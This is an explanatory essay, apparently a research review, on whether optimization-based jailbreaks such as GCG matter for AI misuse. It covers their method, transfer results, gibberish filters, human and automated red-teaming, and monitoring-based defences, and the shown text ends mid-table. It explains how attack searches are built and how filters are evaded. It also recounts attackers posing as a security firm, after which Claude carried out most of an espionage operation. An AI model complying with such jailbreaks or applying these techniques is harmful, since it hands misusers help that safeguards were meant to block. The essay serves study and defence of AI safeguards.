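# Do optimization-based jailbreaks matter for AI safety and misuse?

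## How optimized jailbreaks work and why they alarmed researchers

Companies train chatbots to refuse certain requests, such as requests for bomb-making instructions. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to help with a request its developer trained it to refuse. People write many jailbreaks by hand. They ask the model to play a character without scruples, claim to be researchers who need examples of harmful text, or reword the request until it sounds innocent. Optimization-based jailbreaks come from an automated search. The attacker chooses a numerical measure of how close the model is to complying, and a program repeatedly changes the input, keeping the changes that improve the measure. The result is often an adversarial suffix, a string of usually meaningless text added to the end of a plain request. Since 2023, researchers have disagreed about how much these attacks matter outside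 the laboratory.

Part of the disagreement is about the threat model, meaning who the attacker is, what access and budget they have, and what they want. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, distinguish a malicious user, who wants forbidden help from a chatbot, from a malicious third party, who hides instructions in something like an email that somebody else's AI assistant will read. They add that attacks can be worth studying without a particular attacker in mind. For example, engineers may want to know how a self-driving car copes with the worst possible situation even if they expect nobody to try to crash it. A model can behave well with nearly every ordinary user and still lack worst-case robustness, which is resistance to the best attack an adversary can find.

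A gradient-based search needs white-box access, which the US standards agency NIST (2025) defines as full knowledge of the system. For a language model, that includes the weights and the gradients, which show how a small change in the input would change the output. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic give their chatbot customers only black-box access, which means they can send inputs and read outputs. So the attacker builds the jailbreak on a model whose weights are public and hopes that it also works on the closed one. Success on a model other than the one the attack was built on is called transfer.

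### From images to text

Optimized attacks are older than chatbots. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took pictures that a neural network labelled correctly and searched for the smallest change to the pixels that would produce a wrong label. The changes were hardly visible, yet they made an image classifier called AlexNet label a series of unrelated pictures as ostriches. Random noise did much less damage. When noise made handwritten digits hard for people to read, a network still labelled about half of them correctly, but it got none of the adversarial versions right. A fair share of the altered images also transferred to other networks, including ones with a different design and ones trained on a separate set of pictures.

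This kind of search works well on images because a program can change a pixel's colour value slightly and follow the gradient. Text is harder to search because it comes in tokens (words or pieces of words), which can't be changed slightly. By mid-2023, attempts to optimize text against chatbots had mostly failed, and it was unclear whether the chatbots were robust or the attacks were weak.

Carlini and colleagues tested two existing text attacks, ARCA and GBDA, by letting each control 30 tokens of input to make a model emit a short toxic phrase. Against Vicuna, an open chatbot tuned to avoid such output, the better attack succeeded at most 8% of the time. They then measured how often the attacks find a solution when one is known to exist. They used brute force to find inputs that made GPT-2, an older and smaller model, produce an unlikely word, and had the attacks search for any input with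 the same effect. ARCA succeeded in 11.1% of cases and GBDA in 3.1%. With ten times as many tokens, the rates rose to only 30.6% and 9.5%. Because the attacks missed most of the solutions known to exist, their low success rate on Vicuna was very weak evidence that Vicuna was robust.

Their other experiment had the opposite result. Some open chatbots accept a picture along with the text, and on these the old pixel search worked again. By optimizing an image, Carlini and colleagues got toxic output in every attempt on every such model they tried. The harm was modest, since their check only looked for a toxic word and the small models gave poor advice even when they complied. Still, the experiment showed that some inputs defeat the training. The researchers conjectured that a better text search would break text-only models too, and such a search appeared about a month later.

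### How GCG finds a suffix

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced a better search method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. They acknowledge that they built it largely from existing methods.

Zou and colleagues search for a suffix that makes the model begin its answer by agreeing and repeating the request, along the lines of "Sure, here is how to...". A model that has begun like this usually continues. Targeting one specific harmful text would be too narrow, since a model could answer a request in many ways and the suffix would be useless for the next request. The target repeats the request because a suffix could get the model to say "Sure" alone by changing the subject to something harmless.

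Write *r* for the request, *s* for the suffix and *t* for the affirmative opening. The quantity to minimize, called the loss, is

*L*(*s*) = −log *p*(*t* | *r*, *s*)

where *p*(*t* | *r*, *s*) is the probability that the model, given the request followed by the suffix, begins its answer with exactly *t*. That probability is the product of the probabilities of the opening's tokens, each given everything before it. If the opening has a one-in-a-thousand chance, the loss is about 6.9. At even odds it is about 0.7.

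The suffix in these experiments had 20 tokens. In a later explainer, *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues put the vocabulary of a model like Llama at about 32,000 tokens, which makes some 640,000 ways to change a single token of the suffix. Testing them all at every step would take far too long. GCG uses the gradient to narrow the field:

1. For each position in the suffix, compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the token there. This yields a rough estimate, for every token in the vocabulary, of how much the loss would fall if that token took the place. Keep the 256 most promising at each position.
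2. Draw 512 of these swaps at random, run the model on each altered suffix, and record the real loss.
3. Make the swap with the lowest real loss, and go back to step 1.

Step 2 is needed because a gradient describes the effect of small changes, and replacing a whole token is a big one. The estimate is good enough to make a shortlist but too unreliable to use directly. GCG differs from AutoPrompt, an earlier method, mainly in considering every position in the suffix at each step, whereas AutoPrompt picks one position in advance. When Zou and colleagues used each method to build one suffix on the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 and tried it on 100 new requests, this small change raised the success rate from 35% with AutoPrompt to 84% with GCG. On Vicuna, which is much easier to jailbreak, both methods reached 98%.

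Those suffixes already worked on requests that had played no part in the search. A universal jailbreak is one method that unlocks a wide range of forbidden requests, and GCG gets there by adding up losses:

*L*<sub>total</sub>(*s*) = Σ<sub>*m*</sub> Σ<sub>*j*</sub> −log *p*<sub>*m*</sub>(*t*<sub>*j*</sub> | *r*<sub>*j*</sub>, *s*)

The sum covers several models *m* and a set of requests *j* (25 in the experiments), each with its own affirmative opening. Every term uses the same suffix *s*. The algorithm adds requests one at a time, and only when the current suffix works on all the earlier ones. A suffix that does well on the sum can't depend much on the quirks of one request or one model, which is presumably why it may also work on a model that wasn't used in the search.

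In 2023, it was unclear why gibberish would have this effect. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif, 2025) later traced part of the mechanism in small open models. Just before a chatbot answers, its software inserts a few fixed tokens that mark where the reply begins. A successful GCG suffix supplies most of the information that flows into those tokens, while the harmful request contributes very little. When Ben-Tov and colleagues cut the link from the suffix to those tokens, the jailbreak almost always failed. The suffixes that dominated this flow most strongly also worked on the most requests.

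### The 2023 transfer results

GCG made news because its suffixes also worked on models they weren't built on. In its *ML Safety Newsletter*, the Center for AI Safety (2023) summarized the success rates as 47% against OpenAI's GPT-4, 66% against Google's PaLM-2 and 2.1% against Anthropic's Claude 2. The Center mistakenly wrote that the suffixes were built on Llama 2. Zou and colleagues did attack Llama 2 directly, but for the transfer tests they built two suffixes on the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Vicuna, and a third on those two models plus two sizes of Guanaco, another open chatbot. They tried the suffixes on 388 harmful requests, and the table shows the percentage that succeeded.

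| Model | No attack | Best single short suffix | Any of four suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8 | 47.4 | 86.6 |
| GPT-4 | 8.0 | 34.5 | 46.9 |
| Claude 1 | 0.0 | 37.6 | 47.9 |
| Claude 2 | 0.0 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| PaLM-2 | 0.0 | 36.1 | 66.0 |

The newsletter's figures come from the last column, where an attack counted as successful if at least one of four suffixes worked (the three short ones and a long one made by joining them). With a single short suffix, GPT-4 complied with about a third of the requests, compared with 8% without an attack. For PaLM-2, Zou and colleagues sampled eight answers per request and counted a success if any of them complied. Elsewhere in the paper they report 53.6% for GPT-4, which does not match their table.

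The test for success was also fairly weak. A reply counted if it made "a reasonable attempt at executing the behavior", sometimes by a human's judgement, so instructions that would never work could still pass. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe the field's early measures as crude text matching and use this paper as their example. Even so, raising the success rate on PaLM-2 from 0% to 36% with a string built on another developer's small model was new. But these rates measure how often models failed to refuse, and they are a poor guide to how much useful help an attacker would have got.

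Two details in the paper bear on the later dispute. First, some of the work was manual prompt writing. When the suffixes failed on requests to GPT-3.5, one author reworded the plain-English part of each, taking up to 30 seconds per request, and got nearly all of them through. Second, more optimization did not always help. Transfer to other models rose during the first half of a run and then began to fall, perhaps because the suffix had become too closely fitted to the models it was built on.

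The attacks succeeded more often on GPT-3.5 than on Claude 2, possibly because Vicuna's makers had trained it on ChatGPT's answers. Research on image models had long shown that attacks transfer better between a model and its imitator than between unrelated models. In *Are aligned language models adversarially aligned?*, a talk about this work, Carlini called Vicuna an unintended surrogate for ChatGPT. If that explains the gap, transfer depends on the attacker having an open model that resembles the target, and the high figures for OpenAI's models were partly luck. Zou and colleagues propose testing this by building similar imitators of Claude and GPT-4. They also suspect that a content filter in Claude's chat interface blocked some requests before they reached the model, and the table cannot separate this effect from Vicuna's resemblance to ChatGPT.

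### The precedent of image classifiers

The paper reached the general public at once. Metz (2023), in the *New York Times*, quoted co-author Zico Kolter: "There is no obvious solution." Somesh Jha, a computer security researcher at the University of Wisconsin–Madison and Google, called the paper "a game changer". Zou and colleagues had warned the companies before publication, and the companies could block the suffixes in the paper, but anyone with the code could make more. On the paper's website, Zou and colleagues wrote that it was unclear whether developers could ever fully patch the behaviour.

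That pessimism came from image recognition, where people had been trying to stop the same kind of attack for ten years. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from a single leading conference, all of which claimed to withstand white-box attackers. Seven of them worked by disrupting the gradients that standard attacks follow, on purpose or by accident, so those attacks failed even though adversarial images still existed. Using substitutes for the missing gradients, Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven completely and one partially. They also point out that defences keep failing because a defender has to rule out every method of attack, when a single working one is enough to break the defence.

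One approach that withstood the attacks was adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the model during training and teaches it the right answer to each attack, though the version that Athalye and colleagues tested got only 47% of images right under attack on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes. Accuracy under attack has since improved. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the most robust model on a public leaderboard gets 75.28% right under attack and 93.6% on ordinary pictures, where the best non-robust model reaches 99.5%. These results are for about the easiest version of the problem, in which the attacker may change each pixel only slightly, and Rando and colleagues consider even that version largely unsolved.

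It was less certain than the headlines suggested that the precedent from image recognition would carry over to chatbots. The newsletter that warned of bioweapons built with a jailbroken model also noted that images give an attacker more freedom than text does, so language models might be easier to defend. One obvious defense is a separate filter that catches suspicious inputs before they reach the model. Zou and colleagues expected filters to fail because attackers in image recognition had optimized against the filter and the classifier together. They based this prediction on analogy, and nobody had yet tested it on a serious filter for a chatbot. Zou and colleagues also said that publishing GCG did little immediate harm, since hand-written jailbreaks were already circulating widely. They worried about later systems, which more people would use and which would act on their own.

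That concession left three questions that researchers still dispute. The first is whether attackers need optimization at all, when they can write a prompt by hand with almost no effort, or download an open-weight model (one whose weights are public) and strip out its safeguards. The second is whether preventing catastrophic misuse requires models that withstand the best attack anyone can find. The third is whether the safeguards developers have deployed hold up against people trying to break them.

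## Do attackers need optimization when hand-written prompts and open models exist?

The best-known argument that attackers don't need optimization predates GCG. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that researchers had published many powerful attacks on machine-learning systems, while simple tactics were enough for actual attackers. Security teams therefore gave defences against the powerful attacks low priority.

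The evidence came from systems that detect spam and phishing. Facebook's spam detector has four layers, and the upper ones, which don't necessarily use machine learning, can stop most attacks. A commercial detector of phishing pages failed mostly because web pages changed in ordinary ways that its developers hadn't foreseen, and attackers could get past it with simple tricks that are decades old. In a 2023 poster on the paper, Apruzzese and colleagues report no evidence that anyone had used gradients against the phishing detector. They add that it is close to impossible to prove that no one had, and they end by acknowledging that "maybe real attackers do compute gradients".

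"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients" recommends building threat models around cost, including human time, because attackers won't launch an attack that is too expensive. In a 2021 contest to fool phishing detectors, the winning team used only 320 queries but was the last of the top four to submit its solutions, so counting queries alone would understate the effort its attack took.

Microsoft's AI red team, which attacks the company's own products to find their weaknesses, reached a similar view of generative AI after working on more than 100 products. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Chikanov and colleagues, 2025) says that simple methods often work as well as gradient-based ones, and that hand-written jailbreaks circulate more widely than adversarial suffixes.

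This experience comes from people who see real attacks, so it deserves weight, but spam filters are an imperfect guide to chatbots. A spammer often isn't told why a message failed, while a chatbot answers every attempt, and an attacker can use those answers to guide a search. Attackers can also optimize without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) mentions the slogan about real attackers and replies that they could run much the same search as GCG by trying random changes and keeping the best. Earlier experiments on chatbots had shown that random changes can work better than GCG.

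### Filtering out gibberish

GCG's suffixes don't look like anything a person would write, so a filter that needs little compute can catch them. In *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024) built such a filter and tested how well attackers do when they know about it.

The filter works from counts of neighbouring tokens in about a trillion tokens of web pages, books, code and other text. The chance that token *b* follows token *a* is

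*P*(*b* | *a*) = (number of times *b* follows *a*) / (number of times *a* occurs)

with a small correction for pairs that never occur. For eight tokens in a row, *w*<sub>1</sub> to *w*<sub>8</sub>, the filter computes the perplexity, a measure of how surprising the text is:

perplexity = (Π<sub>*n*=2…8</sub> 1 / *P*(*w*<sub>*n*</sub> | *w*<sub>*n*−1</sub>))<sup>1/7</sup>

If each of the seven pairs has a one-in-a-hundred chance, the perplexity is 100. The filter blocks a prompt when a stretch of eight tokens reaches a perplexity of 38,276, a threshold that lets 99.9% of ordinary text through.

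Even so, the filter cut GCG's success rate to practically zero. It did the same to PRS, a random search that puts the request inside a fixed template, then changes a suffix at random and keeps the changes that make the model more likely to begin its answer by agreeing. Boreiko and colleagues then altered each attack to use only text the filter would pass. They tested the attacks on 300 harmful requests and ten open models with 1 to 13 billion parameters. The table shows average success rates.

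| Attack | How it builds the prompt | Original attack, no filter | Adapted attack, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRS | Template plus a randomly searched suffix | 89% | 82% |
| GCG | Suffix found with gradients | 28% | 24% |
| AutoDAN | Readable prefix, evolved with a language model's help | 22% | 19% |
| PAIR | Another language model rewrites the request | 13% | 13% |
| BEAST | Suffix made of text the model finds likely | 10% | 10% |

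The filter hindered attackers little once they adapted to it, and the attacks designed to read naturally still did worse than PRS and GCG. A stricter threshold helps more. When the filter passed only 95% of ordinary text, random search struggled to exceed a 25% success rate on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, but a company might not accept blocking that many innocent users. Even the lenient filter rejected 29% of the requests in German and 69% in Finnish, compared with 0.3% in English.

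These results counter the objection that a simple filter would make optimized attacks useless. They are weaker evidence on whether attackers need optimization, because no people took part in the comparison. The most successful attack also worked partly because of its template, which is ordinary prompt writing.

### People against automated attacks

*LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) tested human attackers against four defences, all applied to an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. Automated attacks had reported single-digit success rates against these defences. Experienced red-teamers used an ordinary chat window to attempt 240 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. Up to three people attempted each request, with 30 minutes apiece, and human reviewers and GPT-4o then checked the results to remove false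 successes.

Li and colleagues tested three defences against both human red-teamers and six automated attacks, including GCG. The red-teamers' success rate was 20 to 65 percentage points higher than the combined rate for the automated attacks, which counted a request as broken if any of the six worked. Li and colleagues could not run the automated attacks on a fourth defence, a closed system called Cygnet, but the red-teamers broke it on 70.4% of requests. Cygnet's developers had reported a 0% success rate for automated attacks, though Li and colleagues warn against comparing the two figures directly. A successful jailbreak took the red-teamers 13 to 17 minutes on average, depending on the defence.

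The experiment is strong evidence that a defence can stop GCG and still fail against a patient person. It is weaker evidence that people are better than machines at finding jailbreaks, because the people could hold a conversation, while every automated attack had to work in a single message. About 92% of the human successes took more than one turn. Li and colleagues say the results are not a one-to-one comparison and note that human red-teaming costs orders of magnitude more than automated attacks.

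Language models can also carry out conversational attacks. In *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026) ran Crescendo, an attack in which one language model leads another towards a forbidden answer through a series of innocent-looking questions. It succeeded on 149 of 200 HarmBench requests against an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, and the other 51 attempts failed because the attacking model ran out of room for its prompt. This target had no special defence, so the rate can't be compared with the human results, but much of the advantage that humans seemed to have in 2024 may have come from attacking through conversation.

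Conversations are also harder to filter than suffixes. Sheta and colleagues tested a detector on the human jailbreaks that Li's team had collected. It scored 0.98 at distinguishing them from harmless conversations written by a language model, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. When the harmless conversations came from real users instead, the score fell to 0.76, and the threshold chosen on the model-written conversations flagged more than 90% of the real harmless ones. An attacker who expects a filter therefore has a reason to prefer natural conversation to gibberish.

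The largest comparison came a year after Li's. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked twelve published defences and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The majority had originally reported success rates near zero. Nasr and Carlini had both worked on the GCG paper, which makes their choice of methods telling. They used GCG on only one defence, a protective prompt called RPO, where it reached 96%, and they describe gradient attacks on language models as still unreliable. They relied mostly on three other methods:

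- In reinforcement learning, a language model proposes an attack, sees the target's response and a score, and tries again, up to five times. Training then adjusts the attacking model's weights towards what scored well. This reached 98% against RPO and 100% against circuit breakers, a training method that Li's team had also attacked.
- In evolutionary search, a language model rewrites earlier attempts, a second model grades the results from 1 to 10, and the program keeps a varied pool of the best.
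- More than 500 people entered an online contest with $20,000 in prizes.

Nasr and colleagues compared people directly with the evolutionary search in 29 scenarios, and the search did roughly as well as a strong individual but worse than a crowd. In every scenario, at least one contestant succeeded, while the search succeeded in 69% of them using up to 800 queries per scenario. But several hundred people might work on a scenario that the search attempted once. Only three people tried all 29. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the search did better than the other two.

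This evidence is limited because the 29 scenarios and ten of the twelve defences concern prompt injection, in which a third party hides instructions for someone else's AI assistant. Only the other two defences, RPO and circuit breakers, were meant to stop users from getting forbidden help. The automated attacks did extremely well against both, but Nasr and colleagues did not run the human contest on them.

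The optimized attacks in this study also read like hand-written ones. One successful prompt against RPO asked for material for a spy thriller, and others were disguised as notes about office policy. Nasr and colleagues noticed no strategy in the evolutionary search that people hadn't already described. These are still optimization-based jailbreaks, because a program found them by optimizing a score, but a filter for gibberish won't catch them. Attackers therefore no longer have to choose between optimizing a prompt and writing it in plain English. The sceptics are right that attackers can do without GCG, but whether they can do without automated search is a separate question.

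### Do suffixes still transfer?

An attacker without access to a model's weights can use GCG only if its suffixes transfer from other models, and later tests of transfer were much less favourable than the first ones. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) built new suffixes on the same combinations of Vicuna and Guanaco that Zou and colleagues had used, and tried them on 13 open models. They used a classifier to judge the answers and counted only the improvement over the request without a suffix.

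Transfer was inconsistent and worst on models given preference training, which teaches a model to favour the answers that people, or a model standing in for them, rate more highly. On the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Gemma, the average improvement was zero. Suffixes built on one size of Llama 2 didn't work on the other. Meade and colleagues reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but found little transfer to GPT-4. OpenAI may have blocked such suffixes by then, so we can't tell from the GPT-4 result whether the original finding was a fluke.

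Meade and colleagues also concluded that preference-trained models are extremely hard to jailbreak even when the attacker optimizes directly on them, but that now looks wrong. In their tests on the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, direct optimization with GCG raised the success rate by only 4 points. When Boreiko and colleagues attacked the same model with random search and no filter, they succeeded on 96% of requests. Their task was easier, because they searched for a new prompt for each request while Meade and colleagues wanted one suffix for 25 requests. Still, the gap is so large that much of the apparent robustness must have been due to GCG's weakness. Boreiko and colleagues also tried their attacks on OpenAI's GPT models and strong open ones, and report that transfer stayed high for most of them.

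Newer models seem to resist GCG better. In *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran GCG directly on three open models, rather than transferring prompts from another model. As judged by GPT-4o, it succeeded on 62.6% of harmful requests to a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, 39.9% to a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, and 4.0% to OpenAI's 20-billion-parameter GPT-OSS. GPT-OSS was more vulnerable to requests for harmful code, at 12.3%. An older method, which counts an attack as successful if the response lacks refusal phrases like "I'm sorry", gave 93.3% for Qwen and 68.7% for Llama, which suggests how inflated some early results were.

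Tan and colleagues attribute the decline to size, but the three models come from three companies and differ in many other ways, including their safety training. The search was also short, with 200 steps and 100 candidates per step. The original GCG used 500 steps and 512 candidates, so Tan and colleagues tried less than a tenth as many candidates in total, and an attacker with more compute would search longer. The 4% result therefore applies to a short GCG search and doesn't show that larger models are safe from optimization.

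### What known attackers have done

*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, November 2025) describes an operation by a group that Anthropic believes the Chinese state sponsors. According to *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*, by the law firm Paul, Weiss, the group got past Claude's safeguards by pretending to be a cybersecurity company running defensive tests. Claude then carried out 80 to 90% of the operation on its own, against about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. The group did not need an elaborate optimized jailbreak, though it was as likely as any attacker to have the resources to develop one.

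Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, from fraud to biological misuse. CyberScoop (2026) highlighted a Russian-aligned espionage campaign against more than 20 organizations and a group of Chinese undergraduates producing software exploits, and reported that AI had removed the skill advantage state hackers once had over lone criminals. The Next Web (2026), in *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*, used the heading "Cheaper attacks, not new ones". The misuse involved Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Only one case, of distillation (using a model's answers to train another), involved its stronger Fable or Mythos models. The safeguards on the stronger models may have held, but attackers may also have got what they wanted from weaker ones.

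These reports fit the sceptics' view, but they can't show how common optimized jailbreaks are, because they cover only the misuse that developers detect. An attacker can run the search on a private computer and send the developer's model only the finished prompt. A gibberish prompt would stand out, so a lack of such cases is modest evidence that criminals rarely use GCG. But an investigator would probably think a person had written a prompt like the spy-thriller one from Nasr's experiments. Developers also can't see what an attacker does with a downloaded model.

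### Using an open model instead

Someone who has a model's weights can remove its refusals and doesn't need a jailbreak. Meade and colleagues cite earlier research showing that a small amount of further training makes a safety-tuned model more harmful. So jailbreaking a closed model helps an attacker only to the extent that the model is better than the best open one.

Closed models now lead open-weight ones by only a few months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Sebastian Raschka, December 2026) calculated from benchmark scores that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public closed models. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Epoch AI, October 2026) found a gap about twice as long for cybersecurity. A criminal gains little by jailbreaking anything if Kimi can already do the task. If only the newest closed models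 can do it, the criminal could instead wait a few months for an open model to catch up.

A delay of a few months can still matter. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, calls the time between the first appearance of a dangerous capability and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". Her *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) argues that dangerous capabilities will eventually spread and that society should use the buffer to prepare. A jailbreak that works on the day of a model's release gives whoever has it the capability before society has had that time. How much this matters depends on the harm. Three to six months is long enough to find and patch many software flaws, but probably too short to develop and stockpile a new vaccine. The open-weights argument therefore shows that safeguards on closed models provide only limited time,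 which can still be useful.

Open models also help people attack closed ones. They supply the gradients that GCG needs, and an attacker can practise on them repeatedly without risking a ban. In *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards* (September 2026), CyberScoop reported that jailbreaks transfer from small open models to frontier systems. As open models improve, misusers have less need for closed ones, but those who still need the newest closed model may find it easier to jailbreak.

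The sceptics' case depends on how much effort attacks take, and automation has changed that. Li's red-teamers, most of whom had tested at least three leading models before release, spent about 15 minutes on each successful jailbreak. Nasr and colleagues used an evolutionary search in which a language model wrote the prompts. Against models without added defences, its successful attacks took a median of 13 queries for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 58 for OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini. These attacks were prompt injections, and forbidden help with weapons may be harder to get. But an attacker who takes human time into account, as Apruzzese and colleagues recommend, now has a reason to automate the search.

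## Does preventing catastrophic misuse require robust models?

A safeguard that stops nine out of ten attempts at fraud does a lot of good, but it might be nearly useless against biological weapons, because one attacker who gets through could cause a catastrophe. Aidan O'Gara therefore argued in *Adversarial Robustness Could Help Prevent Catastrophic Misuse* (2023) that refusals need to survive determined attackers, and that more AI safety researchers should work on the problem. O'Gara saw robustness as one of several protections, including removing hazardous knowledge from models and strengthening society's defences. O'Gara also assumed that closed models would be more dangerous than open ones, but open models are now only months behind.

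### How far off robust models are

O'Gara expected robustness to be hard, and pointed to a project at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. Redwood had tried to train a story-writing system never to describe anyone getting hurt. Afterward, a researcher using special rewriting tools took about 40 minutes to find a blatant failure.

Rando and colleagues are more pessimistic. In a paper first released in February 2025 and presented at a leading machine-learning conference in 2026, they argue that research on attacking and defending language models "is not making any progress". Two of the four researchers, Javier Rando and Nicholas Carlini, work at Anthropic, so this view isn't confined to critics of AI companies.

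They first explain that jailbreaks are less precisely defined than the standard image problem, which sets an exact limit on how much an attacker can change the pixels. A jailbreak attacker can type anything, and researchers don't agree on what counts as harmful output. Even people struggle to judge it, since someone without expertise can't tell whether bomb-making instructions would work.

The lack of a good automated search for attacks is a more serious problem. On images, gradient methods reliably found more damaging inputs than people could, so withstanding them was a meaningful test of a defence. Rando and colleagues describe the same kind of search on text as close to random, and say that human experts often produce the best attacks. Developers can therefore no longer use an automated attack's low success rate to judge how a model would fare in the worst case. Nasr's later experiments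 weaken this point, because automated search roughly matched strong individual attackers, but nobody knows how much better an attack could get.

Rando and colleagues accept that newer models may be harder to jailbreak than older ones, which they call progress on the average case. Most models still produce harmful output when somebody attacks them hard enough, and rare successful attacks matter more as models become more capable.

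Rando and colleagues also answer several objections. One is that the field looks stuck only because researchers have moved from toy problems to real security. Another is that jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than image attacks, because a classifier has to keep recognizing real cats while rejecting fake ones, whereas a chatbot only has to avoid certain outputs in every context. They reply that dangerous knowledge can take many forms, including answers to a series of innocent questions. A third objection is that several imperfect safeguards together may be enough. They agree that such systems have protected users, but worry that outsiders can't properly test defences that are secret and complicated.

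Rando and colleagues recommend separating two kinds of research. Showing that a real product fails is useful even if "harm" is vaguely defined. Scientific work should concentrate on narrow problems with exact rules, even unrealistic ones, because only these let researchers measure progress. One such problem is jailbreaks that may add only a prefix of fixed length. On this reasoning, gibberish suffixes are worth studying whether or not any criminal uses them. They concede that even the narrow image problem remains unsolved, but argue that a field that can't solve a narrow problem has little hope of solving a broad one.

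### What success rates measure

Published success rates are a poor guide to a model's robustness. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) ran GCG against an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 with several reasonable versions of the software. The success rate ranged from 71% to 85%, depending on details such as the template around the prompt and the model's numerical precision. Without a system message (standing instructions that precede the conversation), it was 47%.

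The test sets are also small, typically 100 to 500 requests. If an attack succeeds on 75 requests out of 150, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 42% to 58%. At that sample size, a defence that appears to cut the success rate from 55% to 45% may have had no effect. Grading adds more error. Beyer and colleagues had two popular grading models judge more than five million answers, and the resulting success rates differed by up to 25% for some attacks.

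Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, found a more basic mistake: researchers often compare attacks that had different numbers of chances. One well-known paper reported 89% for a method that samples many answers under different settings, against 31% for GCG. The sampling method got 392 answers per request and GCG got one. A request with a 1% chance of success per answer has a chance of

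1 − 0.99<sup>392</sup> ≈ 98%

of succeeding at least once in 392 answers. Chouldechova and colleagues then sent plain harmful requests to a small Llama 2 model 50 times each, with the randomness turned up. At least one answer counted as a success for 83% of the requests. The best of 17 published jailbreak methods had scored 88% in an earlier study, though with a different grader.

These criticisms mostly affect comparisons between similar numbers. As Beyer and colleagues acknowledge, a small test is enough when the effect is large, so Nasr's results against published defences still hold. But a success rate that allows 392 attempts is a poor guide to how well an attacker would do if they might lose the account after five.

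### Catching the attacker instead

Redwood Research's reply to O'Gara relies on attackers having few attempts. Redwood's *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI* (2024), by Ryan Greenblatt with contributions from Buck Shlegeris, proposes that companies catch misusers even if they can't build models that resist them.

To guard against biological weapons, the company would remove virology and synthetic biology from its main model's training data. Customers who need help with biology would use a separate model, after showing identification such as a passport and paying perhaps five times the usual price. Several monitoring models would check the exchanges. Some would see only the question and others only the answer, which makes it harder for one trick to work on all of them. Experts would read the most suspicious exchanges. The company would ban anyone it caught attempting a jailbreak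 and report suspected bioterrorists to the FBI.

The plan assumes that a would-be bioterrorist needs something like many hours of expert advice, and so at least hundreds of answers. Suppose that 100 are needed and the monitors catch each one with a probability of only 5%. The chance of catching the attacker in time is

1 − 0.95<sup>100</sup> ≈ 99.4%

With ten answers, the same monitors would catch the attacker only 40% of the time. Greenblatt doubts that so few answers would help much with bioterrorism but says that this might be a crux. The calculation also treats the 100 answers as independent chances to catch the attacker. If a disguise that fools the monitors once fools them every time, the real chance of catching the attacker could be far lower.

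Even a 99.4% chance of stopping each attacker may be too low if many people try. With 200 independent attackers, the chance that at least one gets through is about 70%. Greenblatt proposes that the company react early, by shutting down the biology service or making the monitoring much more reliable if the FBI has more than three open investigations into attempts to build bioweapons with the company's models.

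Safeguards against cybercrime can be less reliable. Thousands of people already hack for a living, so the main danger is that AI makes their labour much cheaper. Greenblatt estimated in 2024 that a company could let through as many as 100,000 criminal queries and still keep the damage below $100 million. The estimate assumes that models aren't vastly better than human hackers. A model that can break into a well-defended network by itself would need far fewer queries to do the same damage.

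O'Gara answered that the plan still depends on automated monitors, which attackers can also try to fool. People could read everything instead, but that would be expensive. If a subscriber sends 300 messages a month and a reviewer spends 15 seconds on each, the review takes 75 minutes and, at $15 an hour, costs $18.75, nearly all of a $20 subscription. Greenblatt agrees that more robust models and monitors would help considerably. They still disagree about whether current robustness is enough when the company also bans attackers, but experiments could settle this. Greenblatt proposes hiring teams of biology and AI experts to see whether they can get about 50 dangerous queries past the monitors. The teams could first practise on open models.

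### A worked example

A simple model shows why that practice matters. The numbers are illustrative and don't come from any real system. Suppose an attacker needs one forbidden answer. Each try succeeds with probability *p*, and after each failure the company bans the account with probability *q*. The attacker keeps trying until one of these things happens. The chance of success before a ban is

*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*q*)

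| Attacker | Chance per try (*p*) | Chance of a ban per failure (*q*) | Accounts | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improvises on one account | 1% | 20% | 1 | 5% |
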